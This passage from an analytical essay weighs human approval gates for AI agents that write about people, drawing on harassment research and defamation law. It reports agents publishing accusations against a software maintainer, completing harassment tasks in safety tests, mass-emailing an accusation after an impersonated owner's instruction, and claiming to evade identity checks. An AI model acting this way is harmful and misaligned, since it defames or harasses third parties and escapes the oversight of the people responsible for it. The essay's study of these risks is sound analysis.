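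The hold also has to apply before the text becomes public anywhere. If an agent drafts its posts in a public GitHub repository, anyone can read them there before they appear on the blog. A hold that ends automatically helps only if someone looks at the message first, because otherwise the agent publishes the same accusation a day later.

### What "irreversible" adds

One objection is that nearly every message is irreversible in the strict sense, even a thank-you email. Many messages also have few readers or none, like the AI Village emails that went to made-up addresses. The posts that received notes in the study by Slaughter and colleagues averaged millions of views, whereas an agent's blog may get a handful. An operator who deletes an unread post within minutes has probably undone it completely, though it's hard to be certain nobody saw or copied it.

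Some mistakes are also easy to correct. The email about the applicant's degree has one reader, and the sender knows the address. If the operator discovers the next morning that the university had listed the applicant under a former surname, the same sender can email that reader a correction, perhaps before the employer has decided. But the operator may never discover the mistake, since the applicant hasn't seen the email. The maintainer will probably see the public comment calling them prejudiced and object within hours, but nobody can list the people who have read it.

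How far a sender can undo a message depends on whether anyone notices the error, whether a correction can reach the people who read the original, and how soon those people act on what they read. The second premise in the argument for an approval gate, that the effect cannot be fully undone, is true in the sense that nobody can guarantee to restore the person described completely to their earlier position. But a prompt correction can sometimes come close.

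Whether a published statement can be taken back matters mostly for deciding when to check it. An operator who finds a mistake in a private file can restore a saved copy. If the mistake is in a published accusation, the person accused is left with any damage that a correction doesn't remove, so checking before sending is more useful than checking afterwards. How much more useful depends on how badly the message could hurt that person. For a thank-you email, checking beforehand has almost no advantage, even though nobody can take the email back.

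## How much harm such messages do, and to whom

Most messages about people hurt nobody, but a few lead to someone losing their job or being afraid to leave the house. The third premise in the argument for requiring approval, that the effect can be serious, is therefore easy to accept, but it is little help to an operator who doesn't know which messages are likely to do serious harm. Nearly all the evidence concerns people harassing other people, so applying it to agents involves some guesswork.

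### What the person loses

Damage to a reputation shows up mostly in what other people stop doing, such as returning calls or offering work. Psychologists usually measure it by asking strangers to rate an invented person, as in the experiments where falsely accused candidates still got lower ratings after a correction. Those ratings don't show how many jobs or contracts people lose because of a false claim. Individual cases, like Sergio Ramirez's failed attempt to buy a car, don't establish how often such harm happens.

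When a message exposes private facts, the person loses control over who knows them, and a correction can't help because the facts are true. The Justice Information Resource Network studied what victims lose when an intimate partner stalks them online, shares intimate images of them, or doxes them (publishes their private information without consent). The losses include bills, and to put a value on the others, the researchers ran a discrete choice experiment, in which people choose between hypothetical options with different prices and outcomes. From those choices, researchers can estimate how much people would pay to avoid each harm.

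A message intimidates someone if it makes them fear what will happen next. It can be private and accurate, like a note from a stranger that names the school the recipient's children attend. Researchers measure intimidation by asking people whether they feared for their safety, whether a doctor has diagnosed them with anxiety or depression, and what they have stopped doing.

Unwanted contact takes time and attention, usually very little from each person. If an agent emails 300 strangers and each spends a minute on the message, the operator has used up five hours of other people's time. Repeated contact is worse, and Incogni (2026), a company that removes people's personal data from websites, counts persistent unwanted contact as cyberstalking.

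### How common online harassment is

Incogni and the National Organization for Women (NOW) surveyed a nationally representative sample of 10,000 American women in January 2026. NOW's *Online Abuse of Women Escalating* reports that almost half of those who had experienced abuse feared for their physical safety. Incogni's business benefits from alarming results. The survey's list of abuse also ranges from stalking to inflammatory comments, so the women in that group had very different experiences.

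Surveys of both sexes are older. The ADL, an American anti-hate organisation, reports that 56% of US adults had experienced online hate or harassment at some point in their lives (ADL, 2024). The sample was 2,479 adults, with a margin of error of two percentage points (The Jerusalem Post, 2024). Severe harassment in the past year had risen from 18% to 22%, and ADL's *Online Hate and Harassment* (2024) suggests weaker enforcement by platforms as one possible reason. In September 2020, the Pew Research Center asked more than 10,000 adults about six kinds of harassment, and 41% had experienced at least one. The Pew Charitable Trusts notes that this was about the same as in 2017, though the abuse had become more severe. The surveys define harassment differently, so the difference between 41% and 56% isn't reliable evidence of a rise.

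The surveys also count people rather than messages, so someone who has received a hundred thousand ordinary emails and one death threat rightly counts as a victim. An operator therefore can't use them to estimate how likely any particular message is to do harm.

### Withdrawal from work and public life

*Tipping point*, a report for UN Women (Posetti, Williams and colleagues, 2026), has the best recent figures on what targets do afterwards. Its survey covered 641 women in 119 countries, most of them journalists, activists, human rights defenders or writers. It found that 41% censored themselves on social media to avoid abuse and 19% did so at work. One journalist resigned and described living on rice porridge. About 24% said a doctor had diagnosed or treated them for anxiety or depression linked to online violence, and 13% said the same of post-traumatic stress disorder.

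The share of women journalists who said they censored themselves rose from 30% in 2020 to 45% in 2025. The difference is statistically significant, but a significance test can't correct for differences between the groups of women who answered the two surveys. Posetti and colleagues recruited respondents through professional networks and say the results can't be generalised to all women in these jobs. Women with bad experiences may also have been more willing to take part. The figures are good evidence that harassment drives some people out of public discussion, but weaker evidence of how many.

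UN Women Australia's *Seven in ten women human rights defenders, activists and journalists* reports that 42% of the women journalists in the same survey had experienced offline harm connected with online violence. A quarter of the respondents had gone to the police, and only a tenth of those said that it led to charges. These findings strengthen the case for stopping the worst messages before they are sent, although they don't show that an approval prompt would do so.

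Research on open-source maintainers mostly measures what happens in the discussion. *Silent Is Not Actually Silent* (2025) examined 81 bug-report threads containing toxic comments, such as insults. In 24 of them, more toxic comments followed the first, and maintainers enforced their code of conduct in only 3. Toxic threads were also less likely to lead to a fix. Maintainers may avoid unpleasant threads, or people may become unpleasant when nobody fixes their bug. *The Landscape of Toxicity* (2025), a larger study of GitHub, somewhat supports the second explanation, since slow fixes were associated with abuse of maintainers.

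Several maintainers interviewed for *Sustaining Maintenance Labor for Healthy Open Source Software Projects through Human Infrastructure* (2024) described aggressive behaviour by people who had submitted code. MJ Rathbun's attack on Shambaugh was a familiar type of dispute, except that the contributor was software.

### How one post draws a crowd

In networked harassment, a post draws many people's attention to one target, and they attack that target without anyone having to organise them. The Laboratorium (2022), an academic blog, recommends a 2021 article by Alice Marwick on how these mobs form. Marwick interviewed 28 people who had experienced online harassment and 9 people who worked on user safety at social platforms.

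According to Marwick, networked harassment starts when someone accuses the target of breaking a moral rule that a group cares about. The accusation may be false, or it may recast something fairly ordinary as an offence. An account with many followers then passes it on, often adding only a scornful line. The followers are outraged, and some write to the target. Each may send a single message and see it as a deserved rebuke. The message also shows the rest of the group that the sender shares its values.

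The target receives all of these messages at once. One musician whom Marwick interviewed had criticised a restaurant for promoting racist stereotypes about Chinese food. People who thought she was the racist sent her hundreds of attacks over several days, including threatening emails, and believed they were enforcing a rule against racism. She became depressed for about a week and afterwards avoided writing about racism or politics. Marwick also cites earlier research in which women scholars and politicians censored themselves online for similar reasons.

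A single accusation can have a large effect because other people repeat it and act on it. Suppose an account with 50,000 followers repeats an accusation and one follower in 200 writes to the target once. The target then receives 250 messages, each from a different person. A rule against repeatedly contacting someone wouldn't apply to any of these senders, or to the original author, who might never have contacted the target.

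Marwick tried to recruit people who had taken part in harassment but couldn't find any willing to talk, so the account of their motives comes mainly from their targets and from platform staff. The study also can't show how often an accusation leads to harassment by a crowd. Presumably most accusations attract no attention.

An agent could start this process by posting one accusation in the right place. MJ Rathbun's post already had the necessary moral framing, since it accused Shambaugh of prejudice and asked readers to take a side. Shambaugh could answer on his blog, and most of the comments he saw did not side with the agent. Someone who first learned of an accusation from 250 angry emails would find it much harder to respond.

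### Tests of whether agents will harass people

Early tests of harmful agents used simulated tools. *AgentHarm* (2024) based its idea of misuse partly on rules like Anthropic's ban on coordinating harassment. *SafeArena* (2025) gave web agents 250 harmful tasks, some of which involved spreading prejudice against a person or group.

More recently, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients*, tested agents that operate ordinary apps on real phones by tapping and typing. The researchers based the tasks on violations that authorities or major media had publicised. Harassment and abuse was the largest category, with 38.1% of the 144 original tasks, though that partly reflects which cases officials choose to publicise. The category included insults, threats, privacy violations and rumours meant to turn people against a target.

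When the researchers told each model to harass someone, GPT-5.4 refused at the first step 51.3% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 32.4% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 7.2%. Several small open-source models never refused. These rates understate how often a model eventually stops, because it can also refuse at a later step. In 50 complete tasks covering all kinds of misuse, GPT-5.4 refused 38 and finished 3, while Gemini finished 43 and the open-source AutoGLM-Phone finished 48. To protect the public, a person had to approve every action and blocked the final one, such as the tap that would have sent an abusive comment.

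These agents had plainly abusive instructions. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) studied instructions that sounded harmless, where the harm was apparent only from the material the agent was handling. Claude Opus 4.5 did something harmful in 8 of 12 harassment tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 9, counting a task as harmful if any of three attempts went wrong. With so few tasks, the difference between the two models means little. In some cases Opus read an abusive message word for word and then sent it on. Ding and colleagues conclude that the model treated sending as neutral delivery, separate from writing the abuse.

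That distinction matters little to the recipient, who gets the same insult either way. Splitting tasks between two models made things worse. All seven systems that did this completed each of the 12 harassment tasks at least once. A model given only the instructions "attach this file" and "click Send" may have too little context to detect the harassment.

Shapira and colleagues showed how one instruction can lead an agent to send an accusation to many people. After the main two weeks of their study, someone posing as an agent's owner invented an emergency, accused a named person of something very serious, and told the agent to warn everybody. The agent emailed its whole mailing list and people outside it. It also tried to post the accusation on Moltbook, and failed only because its account there was already suspended.

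Developers have since released stronger models, which may refuse more often or may be better at completing such tasks. More fundamentally, none of these experiments measured how abuse from an agent affects the recipient. People might take it less seriously than abuse from a human, or they might find it more frightening because an agent can keep sending messages without rest.

### What automation changes about scale

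A personal attack requires research, which used to take time. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) measured how much of that work an agent can do. They took 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked their LinkedIn profiles, removed the obvious identifying details, and asked an agent with web search to identify each person. It correctly identified 226 of them (67%), for $1 to $4 per person. They estimated that the agent did in minutes what could take a human investigator hours.

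Lermen and colleagues warn that most pseudonymous accounts would be harder to identify, because people who link their real names aren't trying hard to hide. The agent also named the wrong person 25 times. One wrong answer in ten is tolerable if the operator is only curious, but if the operator goes on to make an accusation, a wrong answer means accusing someone who had nothing to do with the matter.

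Sending is cheap too. At the rates in the phone tests, a thousand tasks would cost roughly $14 to $215 with the models that the researchers paid to use. Those models were slower than a person, who averaged 78 seconds per task, but two small models running on the researchers' own hardware took 58 and 44 seconds. The main saving is that nobody has to be present while the tasks run. These figures average all kinds of misuse, and sending an email directly would probably cost less than working through a phone app.

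Sun and colleagues also included acts that do harm only when someone repeats them, such as reporting a person's posts to a platform over and over. If an approval rule applied to each report separately, every report would pass. The same goes for a polite email that an agent sends to the same person every morning.

Unwanted messages at this scale have already annoyed many people. Koebler (2026) complains in *There's a 100% Chance AI Agents Are Already Ruining the Internet* that agents now have enough power and permission to be a nuisance. People can also hide behind software in simpler ways. Dupré (2026) reports in *A PR Firm Is Using Fake Publicists With AI-Generated Headshots* that one company pitched stories to journalists through invented publicists. A journalist who blocked one of them could still hear from the others.

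Agents may keep up abuse for longer than people do, but this is mostly an inference. A person who sends abuse may get bored, tired or ashamed, while an agent on a schedule carries on until it finishes, runs out of money or is stopped. MJ Rathbun's 59 hours of activity show that an agent can carry on like this, but nobody has measured how long agents keep contacting a target who doesn't reply.

There is slightly more evidence that such agents can be hard to trace. The agent that wrote to Schneier said it had set up its own mail server and that identity checks hadn't blocked it once in twenty hours, though this is only its own account. Phone agents tap the screen much as people do, so they don't produce the browser signals that websites use to spot automation. Shambaugh says no central company can switch off agents that run on people's own computers. If the target can't find the operator, apologies,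 corrections and lawsuits become less likely.

People have long used simpler bots for harassment. Matias expects both deliberate and unintended harassment by agents to become more common. That prediction is reasonable given the measured drop in cost, but no study has yet shown that more people are being harmed.

### True but cruel messages, praise and criticism of the powerful

A true message can still do harm. Suppose an agent finds out that a schoolteacher spent a month in a psychiatric hospital twelve years ago and posts this to the parents' group. A reviewer who only checked the facts would approve it. The teacher would still lose their privacy, and perhaps the parents' trust. So an approval rule has to cover whether the readers need the information, as well as whether it is correct.

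Praise causes a different problem when an agent produces it in bulk. The email to Rob Pike did harm because there were hundreds of others like it, and because recipients felt that a machine was taking up their time. A limit on how many strangers an agent may contact deals with this problem without affecting an email that thanks a colleague. Asking someone to approve each compliment would be a clumsy remedy.

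People who criticise the powerful often mean to harm them, and rightly so. A critic may want a councillor to lose their seat, for example. Counting that loss as a harm to prevent would shield powerful people, who need protection least.

Powerful people can still be intimidated, though. Half of the writers and other public communicators in the UN Women survey censored themselves on social media, the highest share of any group, even though they had audiences. A sensible rule would let an agent criticise how the councillor voted but not publish the councillor's home address.

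### What makes a message more serious

Five features seem to increase the harm such a message can do. Nobody has tested them together as a scoring system, so they are a reasoned guess based on the evidence and the cases.

Readers can act on a factual accusation, such as a claim that someone lied about a degree, but they can do much less with an opinion, such as that he seems insecure. Still, an opinion that makes a moral judgement can be enough to start networked harassment, even if it contains few facts.

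Sensitive data, such as health records, home addresses and identity numbers, can do harm even when it is correct, and the sender can't make readers forget it. An address also lets a stranger who is hostile online go to the person's home.

A single reader with power over the person described, such as an employer, a landlord or a judge, can do that person serious damage if the message bears on a decision the reader is about to make.

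A call to act, such as "Tell her employer what you think," invites readers to become attackers, and so does posting a work email address beneath an accusation. But leaving out the call is little protection, since according to Marwick, large accounts could set off a crowd without asking for one.

Shambaugh could publish his side, and journalists read it, but a delivery driver falsely accused of theft may have nowhere to reply. Lacking a platform mainly worsens the harm to reputation, because the women in the survey had audiences and still suffered fear or illness.

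The features matter most in combination, so counting them would be misleading. Revealing one person's medical history is serious even when none of the other features are present. But a thank-you note is no more harmful because a powerful person reads it.

The email about the applicant's degree has three of the five features. It makes a factual accusation, it goes to someone who can reject the applicant, and the applicant probably doesn't know about it. The public comment calling a maintainer prejudiced is less serious, but it would become much worse if the agent added the maintainer's phone number or urged readers to complain. The accusation against the contractor harms nobody while it remains a draft. The email of thanks has none of the features, and neither does the post about the councillor's votes, unless an accurate voting record counts as an accusation.

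Some of these features are visible in the text, such as a phone number or a request that people complain. Others depend on who the people are, such as whether the owner of an email address is about to decide on a job application, or whether a named person has anywhere to respond. Whoever checks the message would have to know these things already or find them out.

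## Who is responsible when no human read the text

If an agent emails an employer a false claim about a job applicant, and the applicant finds out, they will want to know who is responsible. The fourth premise in the argument for an approval gate is that, without review, nobody competent and accountable has judged the text. If nobody read the text, nobody judged it, but it is harder to say whether anyone is accountable, because liability under American defamation law usually depends on what the publisher knew or should have known at the time.

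### Fault in American law

Until the 1960s, someone who published a false and damaging statement in the United States could generally be held liable for libel even after taking great care. The U.S. Supreme Court changed this for statements about public officials in *New York Times Co. v. Sullivan* (1964). The Times had printed a full-page advertisement about the treatment of civil rights protesters in Alabama, and it contained several errors. A city commissioner who supervised the police in Montgomery sued, and a jury awarded him $500,000. The Court overturned the award and held that an official must prove actual malice, meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Later rulings extended this requirement to public figures.

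The Times had an approval step. A manager who vetted advertisements approved this one because well-known people had endorsed it and he had no reason to doubt them. Nobody checked it against the paper's own news stories, which would have revealed some of the errors. The Court thought this was negligent at most. It added that having the stories in the paper's files didn't prove that the paper "knew" the truth, because the employees responsible for the advertisement would have had to know it themselves.

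*St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968) made recklessness depend on what the publisher actually thought. A candidate for office in Louisiana had gone on television and repeated a union member's false allegations about a deputy sheriff without checking them. The Court held that failing to check wasn't enough. The deputy had to show that the candidate seriously doubted the allegations and broadcast them anyway. Publishers can't escape liability just by swearing that they believed a story, because a jury may infer doubt if they invented it or if it was so improbable that only a reckless person would have repeated it. The Court conceded that its test could be said to put "a premium on ignorance".

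The Supreme Court later limited how much a publisher can benefit from ignorance. In *Harte-Hanks Communications v. Connaughton* (1989), a newspaper had reason to distrust its source but didn't interview a key witness or listen to a tape that might have settled the matter. The Court held that deliberately avoiding the truth can amount to actual malice, though merely failing to investigate does not.

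The standard is lower for private people. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch, Inc.* (1974), a magazine had published false claims about a Chicago lawyer that its editor had made no effort to verify. The Court let states choose the rule for private people as long as it requires some fault. Most chose negligence, the failure to take reasonable care. The Court reasoned that public figures can usually reply through the media and have mostly chosen public life. The lower standard protects people such as a delivery driver who has nowhere to reply.

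*Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders* (1985) is probably the closest of these cases to the email about the applicant's degree. A credit agency wrongly told five subscribers that a building contractor had filed for bankruptcy. A 17-year-old student whom the agency paid to read court filings had mistaken a former employee's bankruptcy for the contractor's, and the agency had skipped its usual check with the contractor. The Supreme Court let the jury presume damage without proof of actual malice, because the report concerned a private matter. The degree email also concerns a private matter and has very few readers, and one phone call might reveal the mistake.

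Some critics want the Supreme Court to abandon the actual malice rule. The lawyer Alan Dershowitz hoped his case against CNN would overturn it, but Techdirt's *actual malice* page reports that the Court declined to hear the case in mid-2026, so the rule still applies.

### An agent has no state of mind

All of these tests depend on whether a person believed, doubted or neglected something. An agent isn't a legal person, and its operator may never have seen the text. Three years before the matplotlib post, HIIG's researchers wrote a research proposal on whether a bot can insult a human, a question that still seemed hypothetical to them.

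In *Cantrell v. Forest City Publishing* (1974), a privacy case, the U.S. Supreme Court held a newspaper liable for falsehoods that a reporter knowingly put in a story about a family. The newspaper was liable because he wrote the story as part of his job, even though his editors may not have known about the falsehoods. If the matplotlib agent had been a human employee, a court could have asked what that employee believed and held the employer responsible. When an AI agent writes the text, there may be nobody whose knowledge a court can attribute to the operator.

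This puts an operator who never reads the agent's posts in a better position against a public figure than one who reads them and has some doubts. The rule about deliberately avoiding the truth might not cover an operator like the one in the matplotlib case, since someone who doesn't bother to look may not suspect anything. But if someone complains that the agent has posted a falsehood and the operator keeps letting it post without reading the posts, a court could more easily call the next false post reckless.

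A private person who sues only has to show that the operator was careless. A court could ask whether a reasonable operator would let this agent write about people without reading the results, even if nobody doubted a particular sentence. Shambaugh might count as a private person, because few people outside scientific software had heard of him before the post. The attention he received afterwards probably wouldn't change that, because the Supreme Court held in *Hutchinson v. Proxmire* (1979) that defendants can't create their own defence by making someone famous through the statement at issue.

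In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), the law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that courts should judge AI by objective standards such as reasonable care, instead of looking for a mental state in the software. Courts would hold the people and companies that design and use AI to those standards. Ayres and Balkin also argue that nobody should get a lighter duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI one. A shop that would be liable for an employee's careless accusation against a driver should also be liable if software wrote the accusation.

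Holding the operator to a standard of reasonable care works well when an agent defames a private person, because negligence is already an objective standard. It helps public figures less, because the Constitution requires them to prove actual malice, and neither Congress nor a state can replace that with reasonable care. A court could still ask whether the operator was reckless in deploying the agent, but it would have to decide what the operator must have foreseen. It might be enough that the operator knew this agent had already invented details about two people, though knowing only that all models make mistakes seems too general.

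### Fault and defences in England and Wales

In England and Wales, a person suing for defamation doesn't normally have to prove fault, and the defendant must prove that a factual claim is substantially true. An operator's ignorance of what the agent wrote is therefore not a complete defence. Like the fault requirement in America, the serious-harm test limits which claims can succeed, in this case by removing those in which the statement had little effect. In *Lachaux v Independent Print* (2019), the UK Supreme Court held that serious harm depends on the statement's actual impact as well as the meaning of its words.

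Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, expects claimants to struggle with this test when a chatbot makes a false statement to one person who doesn't believe it. The degree email is a stronger case because its single reader might believe it and reject the applicant. Tedone also thinks it is very difficult to determine who, if anyone, is the publisher of an AI-generated statement.

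Some English defamation defences are harder to use when the operator hasn't read the text. The public interest defence requires a reasonable belief that publishing the statement was in the public interest, and an operator can hardly have believed that about a statement they didn't know existed. The defence of honest opinion raises the same problem.

The Defamation Act 1996 provides a defence for someone who was not the author, editor or commercial publisher of a statement, took reasonable care, and had no reason to believe that they were contributing to a defamatory statement. Printers and booksellers are the usual examples. An operator might argue that the software was the author and that they only supplied the account. They would still have to show reasonable care, which would be difficult if they had told the agent to post without asking.

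### The cases against chatbot makers

Published rulings in AI defamation cases mostly concern chatbots and search summaries. The most complete decision is *Walters v. OpenAI*, from a Georgia trial court. The journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit involving a gun-rights group. ChatGPT warned him that it couldn't open the document and that the case was more recent than its training data, but eventually produced a summary that falsely said the lawsuit accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement. Riehl, who was on the group's board and had the real document, established within about 90 minutes that the claim was untrue.

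Walters sued OpenAI. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Lets First AI Libel Case Go Forward*, Judge Tracie Cason at first refused to dismiss the case and did not explain why. In May 2025, after the two sides had gathered evidence, she ruled for OpenAI on three separate grounds.

She found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact, given the warnings and what he knew about ChatGPT. She also found that OpenAI was not at fault. Walters had offered no evidence of the precautions a reasonable publisher would take, and she rejected his argument that OpenAI was negligent to release a chatbot it knew would sometimes make things up. In her view, accepting it would make a developer liable for every error, however careful the developer had been. Her third ground was that Walters couldn't recover damages, because he had admitted that the answer did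 him no harm.

Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) explains that Walters, as a public figure, also had to meet the demanding standard of proving actual malice by clear and convincing evidence. OpenAI's expert described the company's efforts to reduce errors, and Walters didn't call an expert to dispute this. The law professor Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, thinks the case was so weak that it offers limited lessons. He also points out that a company as large as OpenAI more or less sets the industry standard by which a court judges it.

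In July, the Delaware judge Adams (2026) refused to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC*. The activist Robby Starbuck alleges that Google's AI products made 22 false statements about him between August and October 2025, including accusations of serious crimes. Google denies liability but doesn't contend that the statements are true. The ruling is not a finding against Google, because at this stage a judge there has to accept the factual allegations and ask only whether the plaintiff could conceivably win. Adams also didn't decide whether AI output can be defamatory, because Google assumed, for the purposes of its motion, that it can.

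The case differs from Walters's mainly in the warnings Starbuck says he gave. He alleges that he complained publicly about an earlier Google chatbot in 2023 and 2024, and that Google's legal department received two letters from him in the summer of 2025, before any of the 22 statements. Under the rule from the *New York Times* case, he will have to show that the people responsible for the statements acted with actual malice. Adams thought those people might have received the letters and done nothing. She acknowledged that courts have hardly considered how this requirement applies to AI, which a whole team builds and manages.

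Starbuck also relies on the AI's supposed admissions that it was biased against him by design and had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Adams allowed these allegations for now. The admissions seem weak as evidence, because a chatbot that generates false accusations can also generate a false user count. Google's internal records should be much better evidence.

The solar company Wolf River Electric sued Google in Minnesota because an AI summary in its search results falsely stated that the state's attorney general was suing the company. According to *Defamation in the AI Era* (2026), a note by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the company alleges that customers cancelled contracts, and it seeks between $110 million and $210 million in damages. These alleged losses make the lawsuit a better test of harm than the Georgia case. Google moved the lawsuit to federal court, which returned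 it to state court in January 2026.

The federal judge found that Google had acted too late, but did not consider whether the summary was defamatory. yam News' *AI說你犯罪怎麼辦？* (2026), an article from a company that sells reputation services, found no later ruling on that question by mid-November. No court had awarded damages in any of the five disputes the article checked. Starbuck had settled an earlier case against Meta, and an Australian mayor had dropped his complaint against OpenAI mainly because of the cost of suing.

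Another case is a University of Tennessee coach's defamation suit, which Satterfield (2026) presents in *When AI defames, is a human to blame?* as a test for AI-generated content. The important question for agents is whether a human is to blame, because an agent usually has an operator who chose to run it.

### An agent's post and a chatbot's answer

Riehl had asked ChatGPT a question, had seen its warnings and could check its answer against the real lawsuit. An employer who receives an email about an applicant's degree has none of these advantages. The email may come from an ordinary company address, and the employer may not know that an agent wrote it. The AI company's terms of use might warn about mistakes, but the employer never agreed to those terms and has probably never seen them.

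The law firm Haynes Boone lists some questions that the Georgia ruling left open about what happens when a statement reaches many people, others repeat it, the reader believes it, the subject complains to the company, or the subject can prove a loss. An agent's message could easily raise several of these questions at once. The matplotlib post reached many readers and others linked to it, and the degree email could lead to someone losing a job.

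The likely defendant also changes, from the AI company to the agent's operator. A chatbot company returns an answer to the person who asked, so Walters and Starbuck sued the companies. An agent sends its message to outsiders, usually from an account the operator set up. A ruling that OpenAI wasn't negligent in building ChatGPT does little to settle whether an operator was negligent in letting an agent email employers unsupervised.

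If the agent openly identified itself as AI, an operator could still use the Georgia ruling to argue that reasonable readers don't take such a post as fact. That argument may have been more convincing when people mostly knew AI for its mistakes, but Tedone notes that the assumption becomes harder to defend as people come to trust AI and use it in their work. Some readers of the matplotlib post sided with the agent, which had never pretended to be human.

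Complaints also do less to establish an operator's fault with agents than with chatbots. A chatbot can give the same false answer to thousands of people, so a company that ignores a complaint knowingly lets the problem continue. An agent may send the degree email only once. As Quinn Emanuel explains, courts traditionally measure fault at the time of publication, so a complaint the next day can't show what the operator knew when the agent sent the email.

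An operator who learns that a post is false might still be responsible if it stays online. In *Hellar v. Bianco* (1952), a California court considered insulting graffiti about a woman on a tavern's toilet wall. Her husband had asked the bartender to remove it, but the bartender was busy and left it there. The court held that a jury could find the tavern's owners responsible for continuing to publish it. It isn't clear that courts would apply this to websites, but an operator who knows about a false post and can delete it in seconds seems to be in much the same position as the bartender.

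### Who might have to pay

The operator is usually the strongest candidate because they control the agent. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian case about wrong advice on fares, the airline suggested that its website chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to compensate the customer. The case concerned negligent advice, not defamation, but the same excuse would probably fail for an agent's email. However, the operator can be hard to identify. In Delaware, for instance, someone who wants a court to identify an anonymous author must first produce evidence for the parts of the claim that don't depend on the author's identity.

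A user who asks for a damaging message can also be liable. If an employee tells the shop's agent to accuse a driver of theft, the employee has taken part in the accusation even if the agent chose the words. It's harder to blame an employee who asked only for a reply to a complaint and had no reason to expect an accusation. Quinn Emanuel thinks it may be easier to prove fault against people who republish an AI's false claims than against AI companies, because there is a record of what those people asked for, received and did next.

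The model developer knows the most about how often its model invents claims about people, but it may know nothing about a particular message or its subject. *Large Libel Models?* (2023), by the law professor Eugene Volokh, proposes two grounds on which the developer could still be liable. A company that learns its model is repeating a particular falsehood about someone, and doesn't take reasonable steps to block it, could be liable because it now knows the statement is false. A private person who can prove a loss could also sue over negligent design, for example if the company hadn't built in a reasonable check for invented quotations. The design argument suits agents better because it doesn't require a previous complaint. The difficulty, as in Walters's case, is showing what a reasonable developer would have done.

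Congress may change this with the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft that would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, as Transformer describes in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Such a rule might have helped Shambaugh if the agent acted alone, because he could have pursued a company instead of an anonymous operator. It would be less likely to help if the operator ordered the attack. Since the operator used several companies' models, Shambaugh might also have had to find out which company's model wrote the post.

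The developers of the agent software are less likely defendants. OpenClaw is a general tool, and its developers don't know what each copy is doing. A court might still consider the design relevant if the software made it hard to require approval, or if its default instructions encouraged attacks on people. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, but it exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. The directive covers medically recognised psychological injury but not damage to reputation.

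Hosts have strong protection in the United States. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act prevents courts from treating a website or its users as the publisher of information that someone else provided. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court held that this protects a service even after someone complains about the content. A site that hosts an agent's blog is therefore probably protected. EU law gives hosts less protection, because they can lose it if they learn of illegal content and don't act promptly.

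Section 230 is less likely to protect whoever produced the text, because it treats anyone who helps create or develop information as a provider of it. Volokh argues that AI companies fall outside the protection because their models compose new statements. Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* (2025), a commentary by two lawyers, describes a similar distinction between hosting and generating content, but Quinn Emanuel considers the question unsettled. An operator might claim that the agent was the one who provided the text. But the statute refers to a person or entity, and it would be odd if people could avoid liability for posts on their own accounts by having software write them.

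In theory, the agent could have a legal identity. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) mentions a plan by Delaware officials to create a new type of company for businesses that AI runs autonomously. The subject of a false post could sue such a company, but the company might own almost nothing. Unless the law required it to hold insurance or money in reserve, this arrangement could protect the people behind the agent more than the people the agent writes about.

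### What approval does to responsibility

A user who reads an email and approves it knows what it contains and chooses to send it. If the email accuses a public figure and the user doubts the accusation but approves it anyway, the user may have acted with actual malice. The public figure could hardly show that if nobody had seen the text. The approval also leaves a record of the exact wording and the time, which can protect careful people as well. Lawyers writing for Bloomberg Government think human review of sensitive topics can help a company show that it was diligent.

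Common approval practices could also help define reasonable care. In Walters v. OpenAI, Walters couldn't identify any precaution that a careful publisher would have taken and OpenAI hadn't. If most operators required approval for accusations about people, the subject of an accusation could cite that practice against an operator that didn't. At present, the operator could reply that it is normal to leave the decision to a classifier, since Anthropic now makes that the default for many users.

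But a person can approve a message without knowing whether it's true. The manager at the Times read the advertisement and missed its errors. An employee who approves the degree email may know only that the agent searched a university's records and found nothing. If the records are under the applicant's former surname, the employee can't tell that from the text.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish compares the person nearest to an automated system with the part of a car that collapses to protect the driver. The person can take the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the reputation of the system and its builders. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light on the control panel suggested that a valve had closed, but it showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Investigators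 at first put much of the blame on the operators, who had trusted the panel.

An approval card that reads "Degree checked, no record found" could mislead someone in the same way. It would describe the search accurately but give the wrong impression of the applicant. After a complaint, the company could produce the log and point to the employee who clicked "approve".

This shift of blame has legal limits. A company generally remains liable for what its employees do as part of their jobs, and the credit agency, not the student, had to pay the building contractor. The employee may still get a warning or lose their job. Individual users of consumer products are more exposed, because no employer shares the liability and the developer can argue that the user took responsibility by approving the text. The SAFE AI Act could strengthen developers' incentive to ask for approval. If they had to pay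 only for unintended actions, they might ask users to approve everything, in the hope that a click would make an action count as intended.

A person who approves a message may be agreeing that it can go out in their name, or vouching for what it claims. Agreeing to send it is enough for a thank-you email, but someone should vouch for the claim in the degree email. It's fair to hold that person responsible for the claim only if they saw the exact text and the evidence behind it, had time to check, and could refuse without trouble. If the person approving can't vouch for the claim, the record shouldn't suggest that they did.

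Even if someone reads a message carefully before it is sent, the person it describes may have nobody to hold responsible. If the operator in the matplotlib case had used their own computer to approve the attack on Shambaugh, someone would have knowingly published it, but Shambaugh still wouldn't have known who.

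## Whether a check before sending stops harmful messages

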